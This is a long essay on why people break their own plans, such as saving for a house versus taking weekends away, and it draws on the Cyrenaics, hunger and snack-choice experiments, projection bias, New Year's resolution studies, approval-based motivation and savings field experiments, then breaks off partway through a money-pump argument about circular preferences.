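People may also repeat what felt good before, as a rat presses a lever that has given it food. If Nora enjoyed her last few trips, she may book another without imagining how it will feel. The habit can outlast the pleasure that created it, so Nora may keep going back to the same seaside hotel for two years after she has stopped liking it.

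The only explanation here that competes with the cultural one is that people act on present feeling. But much of the evidence for this could also be evidence of expectation or habit, because when Nora enjoys a trip, she usually expected to enjoy it and has often enjoyed it before.

### A spender who never changes her mind

As in the earlier examples, a house is worth 10 to Nora and having no house is worth 4. Suppose a weekend away gives her 8 points of pleasure. Spending is then worth 8 + 4 = 12 and saving is worth 10. If she does the sum a month ahead, she gets the same two numbers. She plans on the 1st to go away and goes on the 28th, so she has no broken resolution to regret.

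This Nora is coherent, but she isn't a pure long-term optimiser, because she cares about what happens along the way as well as how things end. The test in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* counts only final outcomes in its basic form, so an observer who applied it would wrongly conclude that she prefers having no house. She would love a house, but not enough to give up her weekends for it.

Incoherence needs something more, which is a change in how much the pleasure counts. Let p be the pleasure of the weekend and w the weight Nora gives it. She spends when

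w × p + 4 > 10

or in other words when w × p is more than 6. If w is always 1, she goes on any trip worth more than 6 and stays at home for the rest, whenever anyone asks her. A trip worth 5 can make her break a plan only if w rises far enough between the plan and the trip, and present bias is one thing that can raise it.

Discomfort works in the same way. Suppose the weekend isn't an option, but moving money into savings makes Nora feel poor, which subtracts 7 points. Saving is then worth 10 − 7 = 3 and not saving is worth 4, so it is coherent for her not to save. If the discomfort subtracts only 5 points, saving is worth 5 and she plans to do it. But if β, Laibson's measure of present bias, is 0.7, then on the day saving is worth 0.7 × 10 − 5 = 2 to her and not saving is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, so she puts it off.

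### Philosophers of the present

The Cyrenaics, a school of Greek philosophers in the fourth and third centuries BCE, are a useful test of this distinction because they made present pleasure the aim of action. Aristippus of Cyrene, an associate of Socrates, founded the school. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Cyrenaics*, he loved pleasure but did not think it the only thing worth having for its own sake, and his grandson, Aristippus the Younger, developed the doctrine. The grandson held that the proper end of an action is the particular pleasure it brings now, rather than a happy life.

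He had several reasons. He thought pleasure was a smooth motion that is gone once the motion stops, so yesterday's and tomorrow's pleasures exist today only as memories and hopes. He also thought that people can be certain only of what they feel at present. And because bad luck can easily prevent anyone from collecting enough pleasures to make a happy life, he considered the pleasure within reach a more realistic aim.

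It is less clear how a person who believed this would behave. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Cyrenaics thought we should take our pleasures now rather than defer them for better long-term consequences. The encyclopedia's *Aristippus* cites Xenophon, a hostile contemporary, who reported that the school's founder rejected delaying any gratification.

If Nora lived like that, her β would be 0. On the 1st, the house and the weekend of the 28th would both be worth nothing to her, so she would have no reason to plan for either. On the 28th she would go away. She would never own a house, but she would never break a resolution to buy one either. To make a plan and then break it, she would have to care about the future at least a little. If β were 0.01, for example, she would plan to save rather than take any trip worth less than 6, but on the 28th she would abandon that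 plan for any trip worth more than 0.06.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder interpretation, in which the Cyrenaics valued happiness, but only for the pleasures that make it up. Since a person lasts from one year to the next, they can reasonably plan for many pleasant episodes and few painful ones. The Cyrenaics also denied that one pleasure is more pleasant than another, so Nora could only count her pleasures, not score one 8 and another 5. But she could count them decades ahead. If she expected more pleasant evenings from a house than from the weekends, she would save for it and keep saving.

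The surviving evidence is second-hand and some of it comes from opponents, so it is hard to choose between these interpretations. Ancient critics thought the doctrine left people with no rational basis for their choices. The founder's advice to concentrate on the present may have been only a mental exercise for staying cheerful. At least one later member of the school, Theodorus, replaced single pleasures as the goal with joy, a more lasting state.

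On either interpretation, a Cyrenaic wouldn't resolve to save and then break that resolution by going away for the weekend. So valuing present pleasure, even above everything else, doesn't produce Nora's original problem. That problem arises only if the value of the pleasure looks different to her on the 28th than it did on the 1st.

### Hunger, pain and craving

A pleasure can seem more or less attractive depending on how near it is and on the state of the body. In *Out of Control*, the economist George Loewenstein (1996) used the term "visceral factors" for hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods, emotions, pain and craving for a drug. Each feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and also changes how much a person wants other things. Hunger, for example, is unpleasant and makes food more attractive.

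Loewenstein distinguished visceral factors from tastes, which consist of information in memory about how desirable different things are. Tastes resemble the entries in a value table and tend to change slowly, while a visceral factor can come and go within an hour. Hunger can therefore change what Nora does this afternoon without changing her table.

Mild visceral factors do little harm. Someone who is slightly sleepy, for example, may sensibly leave work early. A sleepier person may stay in bed when they had meant to get up, and people who expect this of themselves may put the alarm clock across the room. Extreme sleepiness leaves little room for choice, since "no one decides to fall asleep at the wheel".

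Loewenstein thought this account explains things that discounting can't. A hungry person is likely to be short-sighted about food, but should choose normally between food tomorrow and food the day after, and between money now and money later if the money can't buy food. A person with one discount rate for everything would be equally impatient in all these choices. Discounting also doesn't explain why cookie shops blow the smell of baking into shopping malls, because the smell doesn't make the cookies available any sooner.

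Walter Mischel's experiments with children, early forms of the marshmallow test, support the same conclusion. The children found it harder to wait when either treat was in front of them, even the better one they were waiting for. A photograph of the better treat helped them wait. Loewenstein argues that a real treat makes a child hungry, while a picture reminds the child what the waiting is for.

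In a 1984 study, Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth, and most said they preferred to do without it. Most of these women changed their minds once labour began, including women who had given birth before. None changed their minds before labour. Loewenstein argued that if discounting were the cause, at least some should have done so as the day approached.

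That is a good argument against a smooth hyperbolic curve, but a weaker one against Laibson's model, in which only the immediate present gets extra weight, so nothing would change until the pain started. The study also doesn't show which decision was the mistake. A woman in labour knows more about how much it hurts than she did a month earlier.

People seem to be bad at taking future visceral factors into account, and Loewenstein pointed out that this has two opposite effects. Tonight Nora doesn't feel tomorrow's sleepiness, so she is willing to put the alarm clock out of reach. But for the same reason, she may not see why she needs to.

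Experience may not help much, because pain is hard to remember. In a study by Morley, 41% of people who had described a past pain could recall nothing of the sensation itself, and nobody could feel it again by remembering it. This counts against the idea that people simply learn from how things felt. They may remember that a hangover was bad without being much influenced by the memory the next time somebody offers them a drink.

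Loewenstein also describes a patient who had gained more than a hundred pounds in the years after a brain operation. She said she wasn't hungry and didn't want steak. A few minutes later she saw other patients eating, pushed them aside and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. Then she said again that she wasn't hungry. She was one patient with an injured brain, but her case suggests that something in the body can drive behaviour without any feeling the person can report. If so, we can't assume that someone who gives in to temptation is enjoying it.

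Much of this evidence is anecdotal, and Loewenstein called the paper's main claims "propositions" because they were tentative. An experiment published two years later tested some of them.

### Apples and Mars bars

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. The choices were apples, bananas, crisps, coated nuts, Mars bars and Snickers bars. Each person chose one to receive in a week. A week later the researchers came back and asked what the person wanted now, without mentioning the earlier choice.

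They also varied hunger by making each visit either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, which gave four groups of 50. They told people in advance what time of day they would return.

| Hungry when choosing ahead? | Hungry on the day? | Chose an unhealthy snack ahead | Switched from healthy to unhealthy | Switched from unhealthy to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 82% | 5% |
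| No | Yes | 56% | 82% | 7% |
| Yes | No | 42% | 69% | 0% |
| No | No | 26% | 62% | 8% |

Hunger at the time of ordering affected which snack people chose for a week later, even though that hunger would no longer matter by then. Among people who would receive the snack just after lunch, 42% chose an unhealthy one if they were hungry when they ordered, compared with 26% if they weren't. People also allowed for their future hunger, but not enough.

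How soon participants would get the snack had a larger effect. Overall, about half chose an unhealthy snack a week ahead, and about 83% did so on the day. Random changes of mind can't explain this, because about 71 people switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack and only about five switched the other way.

Misjudging one's future hunger can't explain it either. People in the last row of the table had just eaten on both occasions, so they could predict what they would want from what they wanted already. Yet their unhealthy choices rose from 26% to about 70%. Read and van Leeuwen compared such people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They know how strong the desire is, and are willing to demand self-control next week but not today.

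This finding is some evidence against the view that nearness matters only when it provokes a physical response. The researchers showed people the snacks on both occasions, so the sight of the chocolate was not new the second time. But the experiment can't rule out that expecting to eat something immediately makes a person want it more, as Loewenstein had suggested.

The procedure may have exaggerated the reversals. Many people felt they ought to take the snack they had first chosen, and the researchers reminded them that they could have anything, a reminder people might not get at work or at home.

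Not everyone who ate chocolate had reversed a decision. About 95 people chose an unhealthy snack both in advance and on the day, more than the 71 who switched to one. Judging by their choices, those 95 were like the Nora who plans her weekends and takes them. Someone who saw only what people ate that afternoon could not have told the two groups apart.

### Misjudging a future mood

In the experiment, hunger distorted people's plans even though they knew when they would be hungry. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), turned this kind of mistake into a formula. A person who is in one state and tries to predict how much they will value something in another state arrives at

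(1 − α) × (its value in the future state) + α × (its value in the present state)

If α is 0, the prediction is right. If α is 1, the person assumes they will always feel as they do now. If α is in between, they expect a change in the right direction but underestimate its size.

Suppose a weekend away is worth 3 to Nora when she is rested and 8 when she is exhausted. On the 1st she is rested but knows she will be exhausted by the 28th. If α is 0, she predicts that the weekend will be worth 8, plans to go and goes. Her desire for the trip rises sharply during the month, but she expected it to, so she is consistent. If α is 0.5, she predicts 5.5, which is less than 6, and resolves to save. On the 28th the weekend turns out to be worth 8, and she goes.

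Nora has now broken a resolution without giving any extra weight to the present. She might want somebody to hold her to her plan if the problem is present bias, but if she has misjudged how tired she would be, the plan was the mistake, and holding her to it would make her worse off.

The same bias can lead Nora to buy things she will hardly use. People like a sofa more on some days than on others, and on a day when they like it a lot, they assume they always will. If Nora walks past the shop every day, one such day is enough for her to buy it, and returning a sofa is a nuisance. Loewenstein and colleagues show that when buying is easier than returning, people with this bias buy too many durable goods on average. They also show that such people save less than they planned, because they don't foresee how much they will mind cutting back once they are used to a higher standard of living. Both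 results come from a model, so they show that the bias could have these effects but not how often it does.

The bias may also affect how Nora sees the house. People adapt to most large changes in their lives but tend not to expect to. In one study, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later. Those who got a kidney were less happy with their lives than they had predicted, and those who didn't were happier. If the same is true of houses, having one may be worth only 8 to Nora, and not having one may be worth 5. She would then have good reason to spend money on any weekend worth more than the difference of 3, and would have been too hard on herself for doing so.

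### Who keeps a New Year's resolution

The evidence on snacks and weekends covers days or weeks. The best evidence on longer periods comes from *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* (Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach, 2025), which followed the New Year's resolutions of 2,000 American adults. The study recruited them online around the start of January and surveyed them again in April, August and November. About 40% of the resolutions concerned physical health and 17% concerned money.

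At each survey, people answered six questions about their resolution on a scale from 1 to 7. Three asked whether pursuing it was enjoyable, engaging and a positive experience, and three asked whether it was useful, important and likely to change their life. From April onwards, they also rated how well they had stuck to it. The researchers calculated how well each kind of rating predicted success at the next survey.

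| Ratings and later success | Enjoyment | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| January ratings, success in April | 0.216 | −0.048 |
| April ratings, success in August | 0.099 | 0.007 |
| August ratings, success in November | 0.080 | −0.013 |

The first figure means that people whose enjoyment in January was one standard deviation above average later rated their success about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. This effect is modest, and the later ones are smaller, though the decline could be due to chance. All three figures for enjoyment were statistically significant, but none of those for importance were.

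The 91 people who reported completing their resolution at some point had enjoyed it more in January than those who hadn't (5.73 against 5.18), but had rated it hardly any more important (6.23 against 6.18). Enjoyable resolutions tended to be easier, but enjoyment still predicted completion after the researchers controlled for difficulty.

Yet people seldom choose resolutions for enjoyment. In a follow-up study, 90% of participants said that if they made a resolution, they would choose it for its long-term importance rather than for enjoyment in the moment. In another, importance was a far better predictor than enjoyment of which of 20 popular resolutions people would make. A third group guessed, on average, that importance would matter more than enjoyment for sticking to a healthy diet.

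These findings agree with earlier work by two of the same researchers. Chicago Booth's *Want your New Year's Resolution to stick?* describes five studies of resolutions, studying, exercise and eating vegetables. Immediate rewards predicted how long people persisted, while delayed rewards helped explain why they had set the goal.

### China, step counts and a barcode scanner

Woolley and colleagues ran three more studies to check the result. In China, 500 people described their resolutions before the Chinese New Year, and 267 of them reported back a month later. Their resolutions were mostly about work, study and money. Enjoyment again predicted success (0.31) and importance did not (0.05). However, people's answers to the three questions about importance were not very consistent with each other in this sample, which usually makes a measure worse at predicting.

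The next study replaced self-rated success with step counts. It included 439 Americans who wanted to walk more and whose phones had recorded their steps for the past two weeks. They averaged about 6,500 steps a day. Those who were one standard deviation above average in enjoyment walked about 1,250 more a day, while importance made no significant difference. But they rated their enjoyment after the two weeks, and people who walk a lot may come to like it, or may decide that they must like it because they do it so much.

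Only the last study could show that enjoyment causes persistence, because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. Participants downloaded Yuka, an app that scans the barcodes of food and cosmetics and rates how healthy they are. The researchers described it to one group as a fun new game and to the other as a source of useful and important information. Over the next 24 hours, the "game" group scanned an average of 11.55 products per person and the "information" group scanned 9.18. Among the 763 people in the analysis, a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.003).

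So presenting an activity as fun can make people do about a quarter more of it for a day. The effect may not last longer, since novelty wears off. The paper cites a very large trial of ways to encourage exercise, in which only 8% of the methods still had an effect four weeks later. The study also had no group that heard a neutral description, so talk of important information may have put people off as much as talk of a game attracted them. Scanning shampoo for amusement is also not quite the same as pursuing a goal. The researchers assumed that people willing to install the app wanted to be healthier, but didn't ask them.

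### How much the resolutions study can bear

Only 577 of the original 2,000 people answered all four surveys. Those who finished had been slightly less motivated in January than those who left, in both enjoyment and importance. A more serious concern is that people who gave up on their resolutions may also have stopped answering the surveys. Only 12% of those who answered in November said they had abandoned theirs, which seems low, and the outcomes for the rest are unknown.

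General cheerfulness probably isn't the whole explanation for the link between enjoyment and success. People judged their own success, so a cheerful person might have rated both highly. But a cheerful person would presumably have rated the resolution's importance highly too, and those ratings predicted nothing. The step counts also came from phones, not from people's own estimates.

The narrow spread of the importance ratings is a bigger problem. Hardly anyone makes a resolution that they think is unimportant. The average rating was 6.27 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.85, compared with 5.41 and 1.25 for enjoyment. If everybody had rated importance 7, the ratings could not have predicted who succeeded, even if nobody would have kept a resolution they thought was unimportant.

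In reply, Woolley and colleagues adjusted the Chinese ratings so that both kinds had the same spread, and enjoyment still predicted success better. But rescaling the ratings doesn't add the people missing from the sample, those who think their goal matters little. Woolley and colleagues also point out that importance better predicted which resolutions people made, although it varied less than enjoyment there too. But the difference in variance was much smaller in that study. The variance of importance was about nine-tenths that of enjoyment across the 20 popular resolutions, compared with less than half among the resolutions people had really made. The study therefore shows that enjoyment helps explain who persists among people who already think their goal matters, but not that importance is irrelevant to persisting.

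Most of the link also came from differences between people. Those who generally enjoyed their resolution did better than those who generally didn't. This is weaker evidence that Nora would save more if she found a way to enjoy saving, because people who enjoy it may differ from her in other ways, such as having more money. The researchers also checked whether success led to later enjoyment and found no significant effect. But their estimates (0.043 and 0.037) were roughly half the size of the effects they found of enjoyment on success, so the effect may be real but too small to detect.

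The ratings also may not measure pleasure at the moment of acting. In January, many people had barely started, so they must have been partly predicting how the resolution would feel. Later in the year, they were summing up months of experience. "Engaging" could describe a difficult exam paper, and "a positive experience" could include pride in having finished a miserable run. To measure present feeling, researchers would have to ask people how they felt while they were running, saving or refusing cake. The study fits the view that people follow present pleasure, but it fits the other two views from the start of this section nearly as well.

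Finally, someone who drops an unpleasant resolution may be coherent. Suppose Nora resolves to run every morning, finds that she hates it, and decides that better health in old age isn't worth it. She has acted on what she learned, but the surveys would record her as someone who didn't enjoy pursuing her resolution and failed to keep it.

But that explanation is incomplete if the January ratings mean what they seem to. People who rated their resolution as less enjoyable at the start were less successful by April, yet they had made the resolution knowing it would be unpleasant. The unpleasantness seems to have counted for little when they chose the resolution and for more when they had to carry it out. The coherent spender's weights never change in this way.

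## Whether culture and present feeling work together

People finish medical degrees and pay off mortgages, which is surprising if the dullness of a task counts for more on the day than it did in the plan. Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* suggests an explanation that needs both culture and present feeling. A community decides what is admirable, admiration feels good immediately, and that feeling gets people through steps whose results are years away.

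Byrnes attributes the feeling to "Approval Reward", an innate brain signal that rewards other people's approval, as another rewards eating when hungry. In this account, the signal is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. When Nora tells her friend Zoe about her savings, she feels good if Zoe is pleased and bad if Zoe winces. The signal then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Nora only imagines what Zoe would think. Byrnes thinks it probably fires thousands of times a day in most people, and that it is why they take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

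### Paying for the first step

Byrnes gives the example of an 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor in 15 years and signs up for a chemistry class. She can't have learned to do this from the rewards of being a doctor, because she has never been one. Byrnes argues that something must make the chemistry class attractive to her now, and that this is almost always approval. Perhaps her parents will be delighted tonight, or she can picture their delight.

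Knowing the consequences often does seem too weak to motivate people by itself, as this argument claims. Byrnes mentions people who cannot feel pain, who are often careless about injuries although they know they will suffer for them later. But the student's present motive need not be approval. She may find chemistry interesting, or enjoy imagining herself treating patients. People also stuck longer to New Year's resolutions they enjoyed, and the study did not link that enjoyment to anyone's approval.

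Byrnes's proud saver, who wants to buy a car in three months, is the same case on a smaller scale, and a little pride could make a large difference. For the Nora whose β is 0.7, saving was worth 7.0 on the day and a weekend away was worth 7.8. If saving also gives her 1 point of immediate pride, it is worth 8.0 and she saves. The pride only has to cover the gap of 0.8, not the whole value of the house. Over sixty such choices, with pleasures spread evenly between 0 and 6, she would break her plan about 18 times without pride, about eight times with 1 point of pride per deposit, and never with 2.

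But pride doesn't make her more consistent in general. With 1 point of pride, she breaks her plan for any weekend worth between 5.2 and 7, instead of between 4.2 and 6. The range is higher but just as wide. Similarly, the lessons in Istanbul made children more patient but no more consistent, though nobody knows whether pride was the reason.

Approval can also count in favour of the weekend. If her friends' admiration for her photographs adds 2 points to going away, Nora plans from the start to take any weekend worth more than 4, and breaks her plan for those worth between 2.2 and 4. Her friends have made a mediocre weekend more rewarding without giving her any false belief about houses.

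Byrnes's third example is earning to give, which means taking a better-paid job to donate more to charity. Byrnes reports that most people who hear of it assume the person really wants the perks and the status. Byrnes thinks they are suspicious because they expect the first step of any plan to win approval, and can't see who would approve of this one. The practice has become more common over the past decade, and Byrnes thinks this is probably because a community now admires it. That community has also told many people about the option, so ordinary learning could also explain the growth.

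### When admiration shifts

If approval motivates each step, people should falter when it stops, even if the distant result is worth as much as before. Suppose that at 20 the student makes new friends who find medicine dull and admire people who start companies. Her chemistry class still leads to the same career, but her friends don't admire her for taking it. On Byrnes's account, she is likely to drift away from medicine. If all she had absorbed was a belief that doctors lead good lives, she would have no reason to leave until somebody changed her mind about that.

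One reader of Byrnes's essay described deliberately replacing the imagined person whose approval used to matter with a fictional character. The reader soon began to feel proud of acting for personal benefit, which had almost never happened before, and called the result a mess. This is one person's recollection, but it is the kind of change the account predicts.

The student may also be glad that she has changed. Byrnes distinguishes two sources of people's opinions about their own desires, which are the desires' consequences and approval. Wanting to be a doctor makes her more likely to become one, so she has the idealised agent's reason to protect the desire. Approval works differently. Her friends can't read her mind, but her brain's reward signal can respond to her thoughts, so having an admirable desire feels good in itself. Byrnes thinks people's opinions about their desires come mostly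 from approval, which gives them no particular reason to keep a desire they have. If her friends admire people who reconsider their lives, giving up medicine may feel like an achievement.

The same distinction would explain how Nora can want a weekend away and wish she didn't. She wants the weekend for the usual reasons, while her wish not to want it comes from imagining what people she looks up to would think of her.

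Byrnes allows for exceptions. People usually welcome only changes that look good by their existing standards, so they accept growing up and fear brainwashing. Approval also affects whom a person admires, which can make a desire slightly harder to change. If the student longs to see her grandmother's face at graduation, she wants a particular future event, which gives her a reason to stay keen on medicine until then.

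### What else could explain the pride

Byrnes supports all this with everyday observations and a theory of the brain, but no measurements. The theory places the signal in small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, but these groups are hypothetical, and Byrnes admits that the details are unsettled. Few people would deny that approval feels good, but it is still unclear how much of everyday motivation comes from that feeling and whether it is innate.

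In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes challenges the theory that people genetically inherit ways of thinking and motives specialised for social rules, and proposes a cultural explanation instead. If she is right, people may have to learn part of what makes approval feel good. The combined account could still hold, because Nora's pride would help her save whether she was born with it or acquired it in childhood. Byrnes's signal also isn't quite what Heyes rejects, because it responds to approval rather than to rules as such. But if people do learn part of the feeling, culture would supply that part as well as what people feel it about, and the two explanations would be harder to separate.

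Pride might also accompany Nora's saving without causing any of it. Perhaps she saves because she thinks a house is worth having, and feels proud because she is getting closer to something worthwhile. To test this, somebody would have to change how much approval she gets without changing her opinion of the house.

Another reader complained that if Approval Reward can explain saving for a car, it can be stretched to explain almost anything, and asked what it predicts that other theories don't. Imagined approval makes this problem worse, because when someone perseveres with no visible audience, a defender of the account can always suggest an imagined one. Byrnes (2026) writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that the imagined audience can be Jesus or a cartoon character.

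It is harder to explain why some people spend decades on a project that everyone around them finds pointless. Byrnes's later essay allows for such people by describing two routes to pride. A child may learn everything about Disney princesses because the cool older children at school are interested in them, or because the child loves the films so much that knowing about them gradually becomes part of the child's self-image. Byrnes thinks the second route is important in explaining why "nerds like me" want to find out the truth and share it. That may well be right, but in such cases the community has not settled what is admirable, so the cultural half of the explanation does not apply.

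Byrnes also limits the claim to the median person, setting aside unusually driven people, including most successful scientists and company founders. The account may still be right about Nora. But it leaves out many of the people who pursue distant goals most successfully, so it can't fully explain how people pursue such goals.

People who care little about approval would make a good test. If approval motivates the first step of most plans, they should be bad at long ones. One reader mentioned the laziness and impulsiveness of sociopaths, which would fit that prediction, but Byrnes attributed those traits to chronically low physical arousal and didn't claim them as support. The original essay suggests that sociopaths may be more inclined than most people to act on long-term calculation. Neither point can count for or against the account until someone states in advance what it predicts for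 such people.

### Saving under other people's eyes

Two field experiments changed who could see people's savings, which provides something close to the evidence needed to address the by-product objection. *Saving more in groups* (Kast, Meier and Pomeranz, 2018) studied 2,687 low-income entrepreneurs in Chile, such as street vendors, who already met regularly in 196 groups to repay small loans. The researchers offered everyone a savings account and randomly chose some groups to add public encouragement. Members of those groups could announce a weekly savings goal and bring their deposit slips to the next meetings. Anyone who had met the goal got a sticker, and enough stickers earned a diploma.

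Over the next year, members of these groups made an average of 1.14 deposits, compared with 0.30 in the groups that had only the account. Their average balance was nearly twice as high, at about 8,500 pesos ($17) versus 4,400 ($9). These are small sums, and a minority of members did most of the saving. More than half of those who opened an account in the sticker groups made no deposits after the opening one.

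Other groups got no stickers but an interest rate of 5% instead of 0.3%, and most of their members saved no more than the comparison groups. On a balance of 4,400 pesos, the higher rate is worth only about 200 pesos a year, or 40 cents. Ignoring it was hardly short-sighted, so the result doesn't show that people respond to recognition now and ignore money later.

The other members saw deposits but not withdrawals. Someone who cared only about the sticker could have deposited money, shown the slip and taken the money out again. Withdrawals did not cancel out the extra deposits, so the savers seem to have cared about more than looking good at the meeting.

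A year later, Kast and colleagues tested which part of the programme mattered. They asked 871 people who had opened accounts to set a weekly goal. One group received a weekly text reporting whether they had made their deposit, and a "Savings Buddy" of their choice received the same report. People most often chose a buddy for being strict. A second group received the weekly report without a buddy, along with the share of similar savers who had made a deposit, which averaged a discouraging 6%. A third group received no messages.

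Over three months, people without messages made an average of 0.14 deposits. Messages with a buddy added 0.24 and messages without one added 0.30. The difference between the two could easily be chance. Both effects disappeared when the messages stopped. Kast and colleagues conclude that peer pressure isn't necessary and that regular feedback may matter more. A defender of Approval Reward could reply that a message about a missed deposit makes people imagine what others would think, but this is the kind of stretching the sceptical reader complained about.

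Breza and Chandrasekhar (2019), in *Social Networks, Reputation, and Commitment*, separated the effect of being watched from the effect of being reminded. They studied about 1,300 savers in 60 villages in Karnataka, in southern India. Each saver set a six-month goal before learning whether they would have a monitor, another villager who would hear about their progress every two weeks. The research team visited and reminded savers every two weeks whether or not they had a monitor, so the two groups differed only in having one.

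In the 30 villages where the researchers assigned monitors at random, having a monitor raised savings by 36%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from about 5% to 76%. Among savers without a monitor, 7.2% reached their goal, and having a monitor raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. The savings figure includes cash at home and accounts that the monitor never saw, so people were not simply moving money into the account the monitor could see. Savers with monitors reported working more and cutting unnecessary spending.

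The savers had set their goals before monitors were assigned, so those who got a monitor valued their goals no more than the rest. Other people's attention can therefore make people save, and doesn't just go along with valuing the goal. Monitors did earn a small payment if their saver succeeded, but Breza and Chandrasekhar found no sign that savers adjusted their deposits to earn their monitors the payment.

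### Approval now or reputation later

The Indian result doesn't show that approval has to feel good at the moment of saving. In the model Breza and Chandrasekhar use, a villager saves if

q × [y(1) − y(0)] > c

Here c is the effort of saving, and q is the number of people the saver can expect to deal with later who will have heard how the saving went. The term in brackets is how much more responsible those people will consider someone who saved than someone who didn't. All the benefits come later, for example when a neighbour chooses someone to look after the village funds. A saver who felt no pride would still have a reason to impress the monitor.

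The details fit this model well. A monitor one standard deviation better connected in the village raised savings by a further 17%. A monitor two steps away from the saver in the social network, such as a friend of a friend, produced about 20% more savings than one three steps away. Forty percent of monitored savers heard that their monitor had told others about their progress. But the immediate pleasure of approval could produce much the same pattern, since praise probably feels better when it comes from someone important or socially closer.

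The Chilean buddies may help to separate the effect of immediate approval from that of reputation. A third of them were the saver's son or daughter, and another quarter were the saver's partner. Approval from a daughter should feel at least as good as approval from a neighbour, but she can do less for her mother's reputation. If immediate approval were what mattered, the buddies should have helped, so their failure is easier to explain if reputation mattered more. However, with fewer than 300 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

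Fifteen months after the Indian monitors stopped receiving reports, the gap in savings was about as large as before, though the estimate was less certain (p = 0.12). That doesn't show that people kept up the habit, because money stays in an account unless someone withdraws it. Byrnes's later essay leaves open whether pride can last without occasional approval from real people. The Chilean savers returned to their old habits as soon as the messages ended, which suggests that many people need regular reminders of some kind.

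Approval can also encourage a step that isn't a good one. The Chilean savings groups gave stickers for deposits, and would have done so even if saving had been a mistake. The savers were borrowing at 90% a year, and someone who used the extra savings to borrow less would have paid about 70 cents less interest every three months. A small reserve for emergencies may be worth that cost, and 69% of the participants said they always or frequently regretted not having saved more. Kast and colleagues couldn't tell whether the programme left people better off.

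### What each explanation predicts

The table compares the explanations on three questions. "Culture alone" means people have learned fixed values from others, and "present feeling alone" means they act on pleasures and discomforts that culture hasn't shaped.

| | Culture alone | Present feeling alone | Both together | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does patience differ between groups? | Yes, with what each has learned | Only if bodies or circumstances differ | Yes, with what each admires | It differs, but nobody has shown that admiration is the reason |
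| Does patience differ between rewards? | Yes, and each group can have its own pattern | Yes, in the same pattern everywhere | Yes, in a pattern that custom can change | Rewards differ, and so do the patterns |
| Do choices reverse as a reward comes near? | No | Yes | Yes, and approval affects which temptations cause it | They reverse, but the role of approval is almost untested |

Neither culture nor present feeling is a sufficient explanation alone. People choose fruit for next week and then chocolate when the day comes, which fixed values can't explain. But if feelings owed nothing to culture, it would be hard to explain why children in Japan waited longer for marshmallows than for wrapped gifts, while children in the United States did the opposite.

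But culture and present feeling could both operate without having much to do with each other, so the combined account isn't automatically the best one. Nora may have learned from her parents that she needs a house and also be bad at resisting weekends away. The combined account adds the claim that other people's standards move her because meeting them feels good now. For reversals, the only hint of this link is an exploratory result from Chile, where the stickers may have worked especially well for people whose preferences shift with time.

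An experiment could test the link directly. Researchers would recruit people who earn a monthly wage and have already chosen a savings goal. Everyone would get the same reminder on payday. Within a minute of each deposit, one group would also get a private message of praise from a well-known person who lives far away and whom they will never meet. A second group would get the same messages all together at the end of six months, and would know in advance that they were coming. A third would get only the reminder.

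Since the praise is private and comes from a stranger, it can't improve anyone's standing with the neighbours. If only reputation matters, all three groups should save about the same. If approval works because it feels good now, the first group should save most. The researchers would also ask everyone how much they wanted to save, once a week before payday and again on payday, and draw lots to decide which answer counted. Prompt praise should raise the amount people save on payday, and if it covers most of the temptations they meet, they should also break fewer plans.

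After three months, the famous person would start praising half of the first group for something else they had said they wanted to do, such as learning a language. If the combined account is right, these people should soon save less, even if they still rate their savings goal as highly as at the start. If they kept saving as much, the approval probably wasn't what had kept them saving.

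## Whether rationality requires coherence over time

Praise from friends might keep Nora saving, but it wouldn't show that she ought to save, or that she makes a mistake when she drops her plan. Philosophers who think people ought to be coherent often appeal to exploitation, in what they call a money-pump argument. They say that someone whose preferences don't fit together will, in some circumstances, knowingly pay for something they could have had for free, and that a rational person would never do that.

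### The man with the onion pizza

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with a man whose preferences are circular. He prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and he cares only about which pizza he eats and how much money he has. A waiter lets him swap an onion pizza for mushroom, then the mushroom for pineapple, and he finally pays a cent to get onion back. Like Alex with the computers, he ends up with what he had at the start and less money.

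An obvious objection is that a man who foresees the outcome can refuse to start. Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats this version, though the man doesn't have to refuse the first swap. He knows that if he accepts the second swap and gets a pineapple pizza, he will then pay a cent to get onion back. He would rather have mushroom, so he accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and eats a mushroom pizza without paying anything.

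But *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a version that works even on people who look ahead. The man again starts with onion and knows all the offers in advance, but this time the waiter stops making offers as soon as the man accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First: pay a cent to keep the onion pizza | Onion, a cent poorer | Pineapple, because he will accept the second offer |
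| Second: swap onion for pineapple | Pineapple | Mushroom, because he will accept the third offer |
| Third: swap onion for mushroom | Mushroom | Onion |

He works backwards from the last row. He would accept the third offer because he prefers mushroom to onion. Refusing the second offer would therefore get him mushroom, and he prefers pineapple, so he would accept the second too. Refusing the first offer would then get him pineapple, and he prefers onion even at the cost of a cent, so he pays the waiter a cent to let him keep his own pizza. He loses the cent because he looks ahead. If he had judged each offer by itself, he would have refused the first two and then swapped his onion pizza for a mushroom one for free.

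### What the argument assumes

Written out, the argument against circular preferences has six premises:

1. If someone prefers one thing to another, there is some price, perhaps a tiny one, that they would pay to get it.
2. What it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen.
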